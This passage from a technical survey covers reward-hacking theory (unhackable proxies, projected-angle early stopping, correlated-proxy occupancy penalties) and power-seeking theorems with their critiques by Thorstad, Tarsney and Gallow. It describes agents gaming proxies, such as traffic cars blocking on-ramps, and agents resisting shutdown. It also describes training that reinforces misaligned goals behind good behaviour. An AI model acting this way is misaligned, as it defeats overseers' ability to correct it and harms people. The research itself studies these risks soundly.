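$$\langle r_1, v\rangle = \|r_1\|(1-\cos\theta) > 0, \qquad \langle r_2, v\rangle = -\|r_2\|(1-\cos\theta) < 0.$$

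The step raises the first return and lowers the second, so the pair is hackable. The angle must therefore be zero for an unhackable pair. One projection is then a positive multiple of the other, so the two reward functions rank all policies identically, including those outside the open set.

On the set of all memoryless policies, the only non-constant unhackable proxies are the true reward and the versions of it produced by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. The same is true if we consider only the policies within any fixed margin of the best return, or only those that choose some action with probability at least 90% in every state, because each of these sets contains an open set of policies.

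### Finite sets of policies

The proof relies on moving to nearby policies, and a finite set has none. Skalse and colleagues show that for a finite set, every reward function has a non-constant proxy that is unhackable but ranks the policies differently. Gradually changing the reward function into its negative produces such a proxy. Every pair of policies with different returns must end up in the opposite order, and must tie before it does. At the first tie, no pair has reversed, but two policies that had different returns under the original function now have equal returns.

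The path from the reward function to its negative must avoid constant functions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this is impossible if all the occupancy measures lie on one line, because a linear function on a line can only rise, fall or stay constant. The theorem for finite sets therefore needs an extra condition that excludes this case.

A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for every action except staying in state 1 is unhackable if the agent can choose only among the three vertices of the triangle. B and C score 1 under the proxy and A scores 0, while the true order from best to worst is B, C, A. The proxy becomes hackable if the agent can also toss a biased coin at the start and follow B with probability 90% and A with probability 10%. This mixture scores 0.9 under the proxy and 0.45 under the true reward. Switching from it to C raises the proxy score to 1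 and lowers the true reward to 1/3. Since B and C tie under the proxy, even a tiny gain in proxy reward from avoiding A outweighs the whole difference in true reward between B and C.

An example from Skalse and colleagues shows the same effect. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot simply picks a set of rooms, the pair is unhackable. (A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.) If the robot can randomise, the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both functions, while cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward.

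Most learning algorithms adjust probabilities gradually, so the finite case applies to them only if the comparison is limited to a few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two, a reference policy and the best policy for a proxy corrected with feedback, and proves that the corrected proxy is unhackable with respect to that pair.

### How little geometry the theorem needs

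The proof for open sets uses the linearity of reward and the flat space around the polytope, but it doesn't need the polytope's corners or the convexity of the set of occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the theorem without linearity, using the fact that returns are ratios of polynomials in the policy's probabilities. If the gradients of two returns point in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they point in the same direction throughout an open set, the two returns rank all policies identically. The second case is harder to prove, and it relies on the fact that the values of a ratio of polynomials on a small open set determine it everywhere.

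This version is needed because the paper studies agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment, and returns are not linear in the transition probabilities. The conclusion is the same. If two transition models rank policies differently, and neither makes all policies equal, then every open set of policies contains a pair that the models rank in opposite orders. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two models' transition probabilities differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation, these reversals are limited in size. One policy's return cannot be more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$ above another's under one model and more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$ below it under the other. For a discount rate $\gamma$ of 0.9, this limit is $100\delta$.

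Hackability is also a much weaker finding than hacking, because the theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training would move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition is symmetric, so a reward for washing dishes counts as hackable partly because some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change. Nobody expects an agent to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. To explain actual failures, we need to know which policies an optimiser passes through.

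### The turn at the boundary

Karwowski and colleagues measure the error in a proxy by its projected angle, the angle $\theta$ in the proof above. They then consider steepest ascent, which always moves through the polytope in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. They expect most training methods to roughly follow such a path.

The projected angle for the door counter is 66 degrees. If the agent starts out leaving state 1 half the time and never leaving state 2, its shares are $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0)$ and the direction of steepest ascent is $(-4, 3, -1, 2)$.

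| Point on the path | Chance of leaving state 1 | Chance of leaving state 2 | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Edge BC | 1 | 2/5 | 7/12 | 5/12 |
| Vertex C | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Both rewards rise on the first stretch, the true reward a third as fast as the proxy. The stretch ends on the edge BC, where the agent no longer stays in state 1 and so has no more time there to reallocate. The proxy can now increase only along the edge, towards C. This second move raises the proxy by another 1/12 and returns the true reward to its starting value.

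The same account holds in general. If the projected angle is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises as long as the path runs through the interior. At the boundary, the path turns and follows the projection of the proxy onto the face it has hit. Let $\alpha$ be the angle between the path's current direction and the projected proxy. The true reward can fall only if $\alpha + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees. Along BC, $\alpha$ is 61 degrees.

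Because the polytope is convex, $\alpha$ never decreases along the path. Suppose the proxy rose more steeply on one stretch than on the stretch before it. The straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would then be steeper than the earlier stretch. By convexity this line lies inside the polytope, so steepest ascent would have followed it instead. Each turn therefore takes the path further from the direction of the proxy, and more reward functions can start to fall. This is why failure becomes more likely with more optimisation and less likely with a smaller projected angle.

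### How often the true reward falls

To see how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues ran an experiment in four kinds of environment: gridworlds with sides of 2 to 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent may slip off, trees up to nine levels deep, and random MDPs with 2 to 512 states. They varied the discount rate from 0.5 to 0.99. In each environment they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the other. They then computed maximum-entropy or Boltzmann-rational policies for each proxy and made them steadily less random, rather than using steepest ascent.

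The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. This figure includes any fall, however small, so it measures how common the effect is, not how harmful. The effect was milder for agents that discounted future rewards more heavily. Optimising a proxy can also fail without the true reward rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning language model and found that the proxy climbed steadily while the true reward stayed near zero.

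### Stopping before the turn

If we know an upper bound $\theta$ on the projected angle, we can stop before the true reward has a chance to fall. Let $\eta_i$ be the occupancy measures along the path, and let $r_1$ again be the projected proxy. The rule is to stop at the first $\eta_i$ for which

$$\frac{\langle R_1,\, \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\rangle}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|r_1\| .$$

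The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, which equals $\|r_1\|\cos\alpha$. The inequality therefore means that $\alpha + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, so the next step would lower the return of some reward function within $\theta$ of the proxy. If the path has the convexity property above, the rule also selects the policy on that path with the best worst case over all such reward functions of a given size. For the door counter, any bound between about 29 and 90 degrees stops the agent at the edge BC, where the true reward is highest.

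The rule prevented every fall in the experiment, but it also reduced the true reward, by an average of about 10% in random MDPs and up to 44% in the cliff environment. The losses varied widely. In random MDPs the median loss was only about 0.1%, but some runs lost nearly everything and others ended up better off. The rule loses reward because it stops as soon as one possible true reward would fall, even if most others would still rise. If the door counter had been exactly what the designers wanted, stopping at the edge would have lost an eighth of the best possible score.

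The rule also depends on a reliable bound on the angle. If the real angle is larger, the agent may do as badly as one that never stops. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a different argument for limiting optimisation. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A sufficiently limited agent can still improve on the present, even if the proxy contains only a little of that information.

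### Doubts about the geometric account

Turner, who had used visit distributions to prove the power-seeking theorems, called the paper by Karwowski's group "a really cool insight" for MDP theory and said that theorists had badly neglected this perspective. But he doubted that it was a complete explanation, and he found picking reward functions uniformly at random "extremely dubious". Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so this method makes large angles and failures the normal case.

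He also criticised the assumption that an agent follows the optimal policy for its proxy. Even with this assumption, the best guarantees he knew of allow a loss of about $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error in the reward, or 200 times that error when the discount rate $\gamma$ is 0.99. He thought the paper might do better because it does not focus on optimal policies, but he warned against applying its results to language models.

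The first criticism applies only partly to the experiment, because its proxies range from nearly correct to unrelated. But the 19.3% figure depends on that range and on random rewards, and is little evidence about carefully designed proxies.

A bound on the angle also assumes that the proxy is roughly right across the whole polytope, which does not hold in many well-known failures. In a familiar story, British officials offered a reward for dead snakes, and people responded by farming snakes. The number of dead snakes was a good proxy for snake control while people behaved as usual, but it became useless once the reward led them to start farms.

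### Proxies that are right for ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this into their definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. The two can differ by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

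In one traffic simulation, a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher. But cars trained on the proxy learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps motorway traffic fast while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Write $X$ and $Y$ for the proxy and the true reward, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy's occupancy measure $\eta^b$. For any policy $\pi$ that visits only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits,

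$$\langle Y, \eta^\pi\rangle \;\geq\; \frac1r\Big(\langle X, \eta^\pi\rangle - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\eta^\pi(s,a)-\eta^b(s,a)\big)^2}{\eta^b(s,a)} .$$

The proof splits the proxy into $X = rY + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, where the error $Z$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy's average of $Z$ is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the result. The proof requires reward to be linear in occupancy, but it doesn't use the polytope's boundary.

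Potential shaping can change the correlation, though not the projected angle. With the agent at the start of the path above as the base policy, the correlation between the door counter and the true reward is −1/2, so the guarantee does not apply. Shaping can turn the true reward into $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ without changing any policy's return, and the correlation then becomes +1/2.

### Penalising changes in occupancy

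The guarantee suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a smaller penalty when the correlation is higher. Developers of language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities instead. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot trained on single responses, but over many steps, small changes in action probabilities can add up to a large change in how much time the agent spends in each state. Suppose the two-state agent has a discount rate of 0.99 and never leaves state 2. Raising its chance of leaving state 1 from 0.1% to 1% per step increases its share of time in state 2 from 9% to 50%.

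Laidlaw and colleagues found this effect in a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy counts the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a minimum true reward. They favour $\chi^2$ over the more common KL divergence because $\chi^2$ grows much faster when the agent does things that the base policy rarely does.

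To estimate the penalty, the algorithm trains a second network to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the base policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best setting for each type of penalty.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato-watering gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
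| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, action penalty | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the proxy without a penalty did much worse than the base policy in every environment. Among the proxy-trained policies, those trained with the occupancy penalty did best in every environment, while the action penalty gave essentially no improvement on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose simulations. These results are somewhat better than designers could expect in practice, because choosing the best setting required the true reward, which they would not have.

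Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, retested the method and found that its policies still spent time on state-action pairs that the base policy never visits, where the guarantee does not hold. This happened because the second network had too little training to recognise those pairs, and training it for longer reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues also propose maximising the worst-case return over all reward functions with a given correlation to the proxy, much as Karwowski's group did for a given angle. In five environments, this gave better worst-case returns, which it directly optimises, than the original method, but it was only competitive on the true reward.

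## The view that symmetry matters and convexity does not

The theorem on unhackable rewards doesn't use the polytope's corners, and the power-seeking theorem uses even less of the geometry. The proof of the power-seeking theorem pairs each reward function that favours the smaller set of options with a relabelled one that favours the larger set. This pairing doesn't require the agent to maximise anything, linear or otherwise. If the pairing is all that matters, the result should also hold for agents that are poorly trained or easily satisfied, and in settings without occupancy measures.

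### Retargetable decisions

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) turns this idea into a theorem. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes, and let $f(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that a decision procedure with parameter $\theta$ picks an outcome in $A$. The parameter may be a reward function or any other setting that permutations can rearrange. The orbit of $\theta$ is the set of all its permuted versions. We say $\theta$ favours $A$ if $f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta)$.

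A procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is one permutation that turns every parameter favouring $A$ into one favouring $B$. It is multiply retargetable if, for each orbit, there are $n$ permutations $\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_n$ that meet three conditions for every $\theta$ in the orbit that favours $A$:

- Each $\phi_i\theta$ favours $B$.
- Each $\phi_i\theta$ is a parameter the procedure allows.
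- If $i \neq j$, then $\phi_i\theta$ differs from $\phi_j\theta'$ for every $\theta'$ in the orbit that favours $A$.

Theorem 3.6 states that at least $n$ times as many parameters in each orbit then favour $B$ as favour $A$. To prove it, let $O_A$ and $O_B$ be the parameters in one orbit that favour $A$ and $B$. By the first two conditions, each image $\phi_i O_A$ lies inside $O_B$. Each image is as large as $O_A$, because permutations are reversible, and by the third condition no two images overlap. Hence

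$$|O_B| \;\geq\; \Big|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i O_A\Big| \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_i O_A| \;=\; n\,|O_A| .$$

The earlier proof for MDPs, which used a single involution, gave only the case $n = 1$.

### Three outcomes for Pac-Man

Suppose Pac-Man is at a fork. Going left leads to a ghost and immediate death, and going right leads to a choice between a cherry and an apple. Let $A$ contain death and $B$ contain the two fruits. Each triple in the table lists the utilities of death, cherry and apple, in that order.

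| Death is best | Swap death and cherry | Swap death and apple |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 5, 0) | (5, 10, 0): cherry is best | (0, 5, 10): apple is best |
| (10, 0, 5) | (0, 10, 5): cherry is best | (5, 0, 10): apple is best |

These six triples form one orbit. The first column is $O_A$, and the other two are its images. The images do not overlap, so twice as many utility functions favour survival as favour death.

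Turner's blog post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* gives a general bound for optimal agents. If $n$ separate copies of the smaller set fit inside the larger one, the larger set is optimal for at least $n/(n+1)$ of every orbit. If death allows 2 outcomes and survival allows 51, then 25 copies fit, and the bound is 25/26. Turner conjectured that the right figure is 51/53. If survival allows trillions of outcomes, the bound is very close to one. Such a fraction is not necessarily a probability, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which criticises the 2021 theorem, says that many of its objections probably apply to the later theorems that extend it.

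### Which decision rules qualify

Pac-Man has a two-to-one tendency to survive under any decision rule that treats the outcomes alike, including utility maximisation. A rule treats outcomes alike if swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps their chances of being chosen. Consider the utility functions for which such a rule picks death with probability above one half. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry in each one gives a set of functions for which the rule picks the cherry with that same probability, and swapping death with the apple gives a set for the apple. These two sets cannot overlap, because two outcomes cannot both have a probability above one half. Turner and Tadepalli prove a more general version for decisions that depend only on the expected utilities of the options.

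An agent that minimises utility therefore tends to survive too. It picks death only when death has utility 0, which is true of two triples in the table. A satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 favours survival for two triples and is equally likely to choose survival or death for the other four. These rules are the best evidence for the symmetry view. The counting argument covers both satisficers and Boltzmann-rational agents, even though a satisficer has no reason to choose a vertex of any polytope and a Boltzmann-rational agent gives every option some probability.

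The parameter does not have to describe what the agent wants. For example, suppose a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks death only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number retargets the rule.

Choosing an outcome uniformly at random also qualifies. The agent then survives with probability 2/3 whatever the parameter, so no parameter makes death more likely than survival and the conditions hold trivially. A rule that always chose the cherry would qualify for the same reason, although changing the parameter could not redirect it, so "retargetable" is a slightly misleading name. The "stubborn" rule, which always picks death, does not qualify, because it makes death more likely than survival for every parameter, and permuting the parameter cannot change that.

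The random rule picks a random outcome and then brings it about, which takes skill. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that moved at random through a maze full of ghosts would usually die.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theory to a larger example, Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. The player starts in a room with five available actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Going down takes the player down a ladder.

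The first question is how often an agent descends the ladder as its first action. One decision rule is a bandit learner, which tries actions repeatedly, estimates their rewards and finally chooses the action with the highest estimate. If it explores on 10% of trials, choosing uniformly at random among the four actions it does not currently prefer, its chance of never trying the best action in 100 trials is at most $0.975^{100}$, or about 8%. It therefore behaves much like a maximiser, and Turner and Tadepalli support this heuristic argument with a proof.

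The second question is whether the agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. If the reward depends on the final screen, permuting the rewards across all possible screens produces reward functions that look like noise and no designer would write. Turner raised this problem earlier in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. The second condition for multiple retargetability addresses it by restricting which parameters count. In the later steps of the argument, the reward depends only on the items the agent holds at the end, and the permutations rearrange only the values of keys, swords, torches and amulets.

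| Decision procedure | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser or bandit learner choosing a first action | at least four times as many permutations favour the other four actions as favour the ladder | proved |
| Maximiser choosing the final screen | leaving is favoured by at least the ratio of "leave" screens to "stay" screens, rounded down | proved, but the claim that this ratio is large is informal |
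| DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, rewarded for items | not retargetable, because it never leaves the room | based on its performance in the game |
| A hypothetical algorithm that can explore three more rooms | retargetable by swapping the values of key and sword | argued, assuming that it finds the best items it can reach |
| Go-Explore, which solved the game | more retargetable than DQN | judged likely |
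| Advanced reinforcement learning in the real world | trained agents will tend to seek power | speculation |

The argument for the hypothetical algorithm does not need a permutation or any other symmetry, because dominance is enough. According to the paper's list, an agent that leaves can finish with both a sword and a key, while one that stays can have at most a key. If every item has positive value, holding both is always better, so leaving is best for every such reward function.

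The first two rows can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the agent will die unless it descends the ladder. Most permutations favour one of the four fatal actions if rewards depend on the action, but most favour descending if rewards depend on where the agent ends up. The theorem holds in both cases, but it does not determine what a trained agent's parameters permute. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying and less useful in practice than retargetability over outcomes.

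### Decision trees and arbitrary utilities

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also drops the MDP. An agent moves through a finite decision tree, whose nodes are choices or chance events, until it reaches one of at least three outcomes. Its utility function can be any function of the outcomes, so it need not be a discounted sum of rewards. The agent maximises expected utility. Each of its strategies produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome.

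The paper models ignorance about the agent's goals with a random utility function. Its distribution must be symmetric under permutations of the outcomes, give positive probability to every region of positive volume, and almost never make all outcomes equally good. The agent chooses between two branches of the tree. A ranking of branches is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked branch as the lower, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability one, in each case for every distribution that meets the conditions. The paper tests four definitions of "more power".

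| The more powerful branch's set of lotteries | Convergence claimed |
|---|---|
| contains the other set and more | strict |
| contains the other set in its interior | absolute |
| contains a relabelled copy of the other set and more | weak only |
| contains a relabelled copy of the other set in its interior | strict |

The second row has the simplest proof. If we take the best lottery in the smaller set and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, the result is still in the larger set. The larger set is therefore always strictly better, and an agent would accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

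The first row covers some familiar instrumental goals. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same lottery that would have followed its destruction, so survival rarely removes options. Free information never removes options, because the agent can ignore it. But real choices nearly always involve giving up some options to get others, so the set of options after one choice seldom contains the set after another. This is why the paper adds the relabelled versions.

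Even these leave many pairs of branches unranked. With three outcomes, suppose one branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/2. The other lets it choose one outcome to get with probability 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the rest. If the utilities are 0, $m$ and 1, the first branch is worth $(1+m)/2$ and the second $(3+m)/5$. When $m$ is above 1/3, the agent prefers the first branch because avoiding the worst outcome matters more than a better chance of the best, and when $m$ is below 1/3 it prefers the second. Permuting the utilities does not change the choice, so all utility functions in an orbit favor the same branch, but different orbits can favor different branches. The paper proves that no complete ranking of branches can be convergent, even weakly.

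An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power makes every possible lottery over outcomes available, so no other position can be better for any utility function. The value of a position changes continuously with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent that can secure any outcome with probability 95% can get at least 95% of the way from its worst outcome to its best in expected utility. It may still decline such power if its prospects are already good or the attempt has serious downsides. According to the paper, convergence should predict much less in a world with many competing powers, where nobody can hope for such control.

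### When a relabelled copy is not an equal

The last two rows of the table need a further condition. Consider three lotteries that assign the same probabilities to the outcomes in rotated order.

| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Y | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Z | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Suppose the agent values exactly one outcome, and each outcome is equally likely to be that one. X is better than Y if the valued outcome is 2 or 3, so the agent prefers X with probability 2/3, even though Y is a relabelled copy of X. (This distribution gives most utility functions probability zero, but a distribution concentrated very close to these utilities meets all the paper's conditions and gives almost the same result.) The paper's proof of weak convergence assumes that a set and its relabelled copy are always equally likely to be preferred, but in this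 example they are not. The claim in the fourth row also fails if we replace Y with a tiny region around Y.

The claims hold if the permutation is its own inverse, as Turner and colleagues require in their MDP theorem. Applying such a permutation to the utilities exchanges the set with its copy, so neither can be favoured. The paper's examples use simple swaps, so they are unaffected.

The agent also prefers Y to Z, and Z to X, each with probability 2/3, so the three lotteries form a cycle. *Natural Abstraction*, a blog post about which information different agents would choose to keep, reports cycles of this kind, so it compares options by their average best value over a symmetric distribution of utility functions instead of by pairwise votes. By that measure, X, Y and Z are equal, and so are any set and a copy of it relabelled by any permutation.

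### What convexity still adds

The lotteries available in a finite decision tree form a convex polytope because the agent can randomise among finitely many strategies. Replacing the MDP with a decision tree therefore preserves convexity, which three kinds of argument still use.

First, convexity identifies options that a maximiser can ignore. Suppose the path on Pac-Man's left leads to a sealed box instead of a ghost, and the box contains the cherry or the apple with equal probability. A maximiser never strictly prefers the box to the better fruit, because the box's value is the average of the two fruits' values. No permutation turns the box into a single fruit, so relabelling does not settle the comparison. This use of convexity is limited to maximisers, since a Boltzmann-rational agent will take the box some of the time.

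Second, linearity can support a comparison even when chance breaks the exact symmetry. Suppose a second ghost on the right kills Pac-Man 10% of the time. No permutation turns certain death into a lottery with a 10% chance of death. But if $c$ and $d$ are the utilities of the cherry and death, then $0.9c + 0.1d$ is greater than $d$ exactly when $c$ is greater than $d$, so going right is still better under the same four triples in the table. This argument would fail if the accident led to some fourth outcome. In *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner suggests that approximate copies should still approximately obey the theorem, because an option's chance of being optimal under uniform rewards should change continuously with the available visit distributions. That argument relies on measuring normal cones rather than counting permutations.

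Third, convexity helps show when a preference does not hold. *Natural Abstraction* proves that if one option's lotteries include a relabelled copy of another's, the first has at least as high an average best value under every symmetric distribution. This direction needs only symmetry. For a partial converse, suppose the first option has at least as high an average under every symmetric distribution. Then any lottery that the second option offers under every relabelling must be a mixture of lotteries that the first offers under some relabelling. Otherwise, a hyperplane would separate it from all those mixtures, giving a utility function under which it has a higher value than any of them. Averaging over that function's orbit would give a symmetric distribution under which the second option has the higher average. The proof of strict convergence for decision trees also uses a separating hyperplane.

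### Identifiability and unhackability

Permutation symmetry cannot explain which reward functions an observer can tell apart. In the two-state example, the identity is the only permutation of the four state-action pairs that maps the set of vertices to itself, at a discount rate of either 1/2 or 0.9. The permutation symmetries are therefore the same at both rates, but the reward changes that an observer cannot detect from behaviour are different, which is why observing the agent at both rates revealed more than observing it at one. Finding those changes requires linear algebra but not convexity.

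Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about irrational agents rests on a different kind of symmetry, which reverses the sign of the reward and turns the maximiser into a minimiser.

The unhackability theorem cannot follow from permutation symmetry alone either. In the two-state example, the earlier proxy that rewards every action except staying in state 1 is unhackable if the agent must choose one of the triangle's three vertices, but hackable if it can also mix them. The two cases have the same symmetries, because a permutation maps the set of vertices to itself exactly when it maps the whole triangle to itself.

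The difference is that the agent can make small changes in every direction within the triangle, which would also be true of a non-convex set. Convexity matters more for how optimisation goes wrong, because Karwowski's group relies on it to show that steepest ascent never turns back towards the proxy's direction.

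## The view that the theorems say little about real agents

Symmetry and convexity are rival explanations of why the theorems hold, but some critics who accept the proofs doubt that we can learn much from them about the AI systems people will build. The philosopher David Thorstad argues this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which focuses on the 2021 theorems about optimal policies. Turner, who proved those theorems, has reached a similar conclusion for a different reason.

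### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe by seeking power depends on the premise that many agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. This is a stronger claim than that power would help with many goals, or that many agents would pursue some of it. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

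He argues that the theorems support the much weaker claim that if an agent already has dangerous goals, it would probably resist shutdown. That explains why people might fail to stop such an agent, but not why it would have such goals. Turner and colleagues fill this gap with a conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. But POWER is only the ability to achieve goals in general, so an agent that wants to save the whales seeks it too.

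This objection succeeds against the claim that the theorems prove catastrophe, which Turner and colleagues themselves reject. The weaker claim still matters, because developers need to be able to switch off an agent whose goals turn out to be wrong, and such mistakes are harder to correct if most wrong goals give the agent a reason to resist.

Whether an agent that resists people also disempowers them depends on how far its aims conflict with theirs. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not defer to each other.

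*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) tries to supply the missing premise by looking at training instead of counting goals. A system with broad, misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, so it would earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the goals behind its good behaviour. Unlike the theorems, this argument gives a reason why dangerous goals might persist, but it assumes that the system already has them.

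### Dreamland

In the case study with two hallways, shutdown is a single terminal state, T. Thorstad replaces T with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave. Within it, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state stands for a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent can do in the hallways and rooms. The theorem then implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal at any discount rate.

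Three states are enough if the agent can also stay in any of them. They can represent the right hallway and its two rooms, except that the agent now has the added option of staying in the hallway. The table shows how often each region contains the best long-run outcome when rewards are independent and uniform.

| States in Dreamland | Dreamland | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 24% | 29% | 47% |
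| 2 | 38% | 23% | 38% |
| 10 | 76% | 8% | 15% |
| 100 | 97% | 1% | 2% |

Merging states also changes the figures. The chance that ordinary shutdown is best rises from 24% to 33% if the model treats each side as a single outcome, and to 50% if it distinguishes only "on" from "off".

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, because designers can provide a Dreamland. Or they could reply that an intelligent agent would see that all the dreams are much alike and value them about equally. But the argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on there being many alternatives to that one state, and defenders who give this reply concede that the number of states may not matter.

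The second option is more defensible than Thorstad suggests. A sensible count permutes only values that the agent can assign separately. If an agent must value every dream equally, Dreamland counts as one outcome, and its share returns to 24%. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on retargetability is compatible with this, because it requires each permuted parameter to be one that the decision procedure allows. The same rule applies outside Dreamland, so R1 and R2 also count as one outcome if the agent cannot value them differently.

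The count therefore depends on which outcomes the agent's goals distinguish, and the MDP does not specify this. Real goals plausibly distinguish more among futures in which the agent is active than among ways of being off, but this is an assumption about goals that the environment's symmetries cannot establish. The first option is also less reassuring than it looks, because a real Dreamland would need hardware and electricity, and an agent that wanted to stay there would have a reason to protect both.

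### What an agent could easily have valued

Thorstad's remaining objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the list of outcomes. An agent that values T at 3, the left rooms at 2, the right rooms at 1 and everything else at 0 will shut itself down. It would go right if the values of T and R2 were swapped, and left if those of T and L1 were swapped. If the agent maximises average reward, shutdown is the unique best outcome in only 321 of the 1,680 arrangements of these values, or 19%. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the other arrangements matter only if it could easily have had them.

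He compares this with a choice between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If we add blackmail and murder at still lower values, a crime ranks highest in three quarters of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options. He is still unlikely to commit one, because nothing in his upbringing was likely to shuffle his values this way. He argues that a superintelligent agent trained on reasonably good data would likewise not need anything close to perfect moral learning to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity.

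Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that weighting reward functions equally (the counting measure) may not match how likely designers are to choose each one. They defend equal weights as a starting point for someone with no other information, and add that designers may struggle to specify good rewards even when they try.

Turner has also argued that a preference for simple reward functions does not remove the problem. Given a program that computes a reward function favouring shutdown, a few extra lines can swap the rewards of two suitable states, so that the new reward function favours survival. If the swap takes $k$ extra bits, and each extra bit halves a program's probability, then reward functions that favour survival have at least $2^{-k}$ times the total probability of those that favour shutdown. For $k = 20$, this bound is about one millionth. The true ratio could be much higher,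 but the argument shows only that a preference for simplicity does not rule out power-seeking, not that power-seeking is likely.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and asks how it would then behave. A desire function gives each possible world a number. Gallow assumes that these numbers are independent and that each is symmetrically distributed around the same expected value. A world includes the agent's choice, so two choices never lead to the same world. An agent can therefore prefer continuing to calculate the digits of π to taking a break to disempower humanity.

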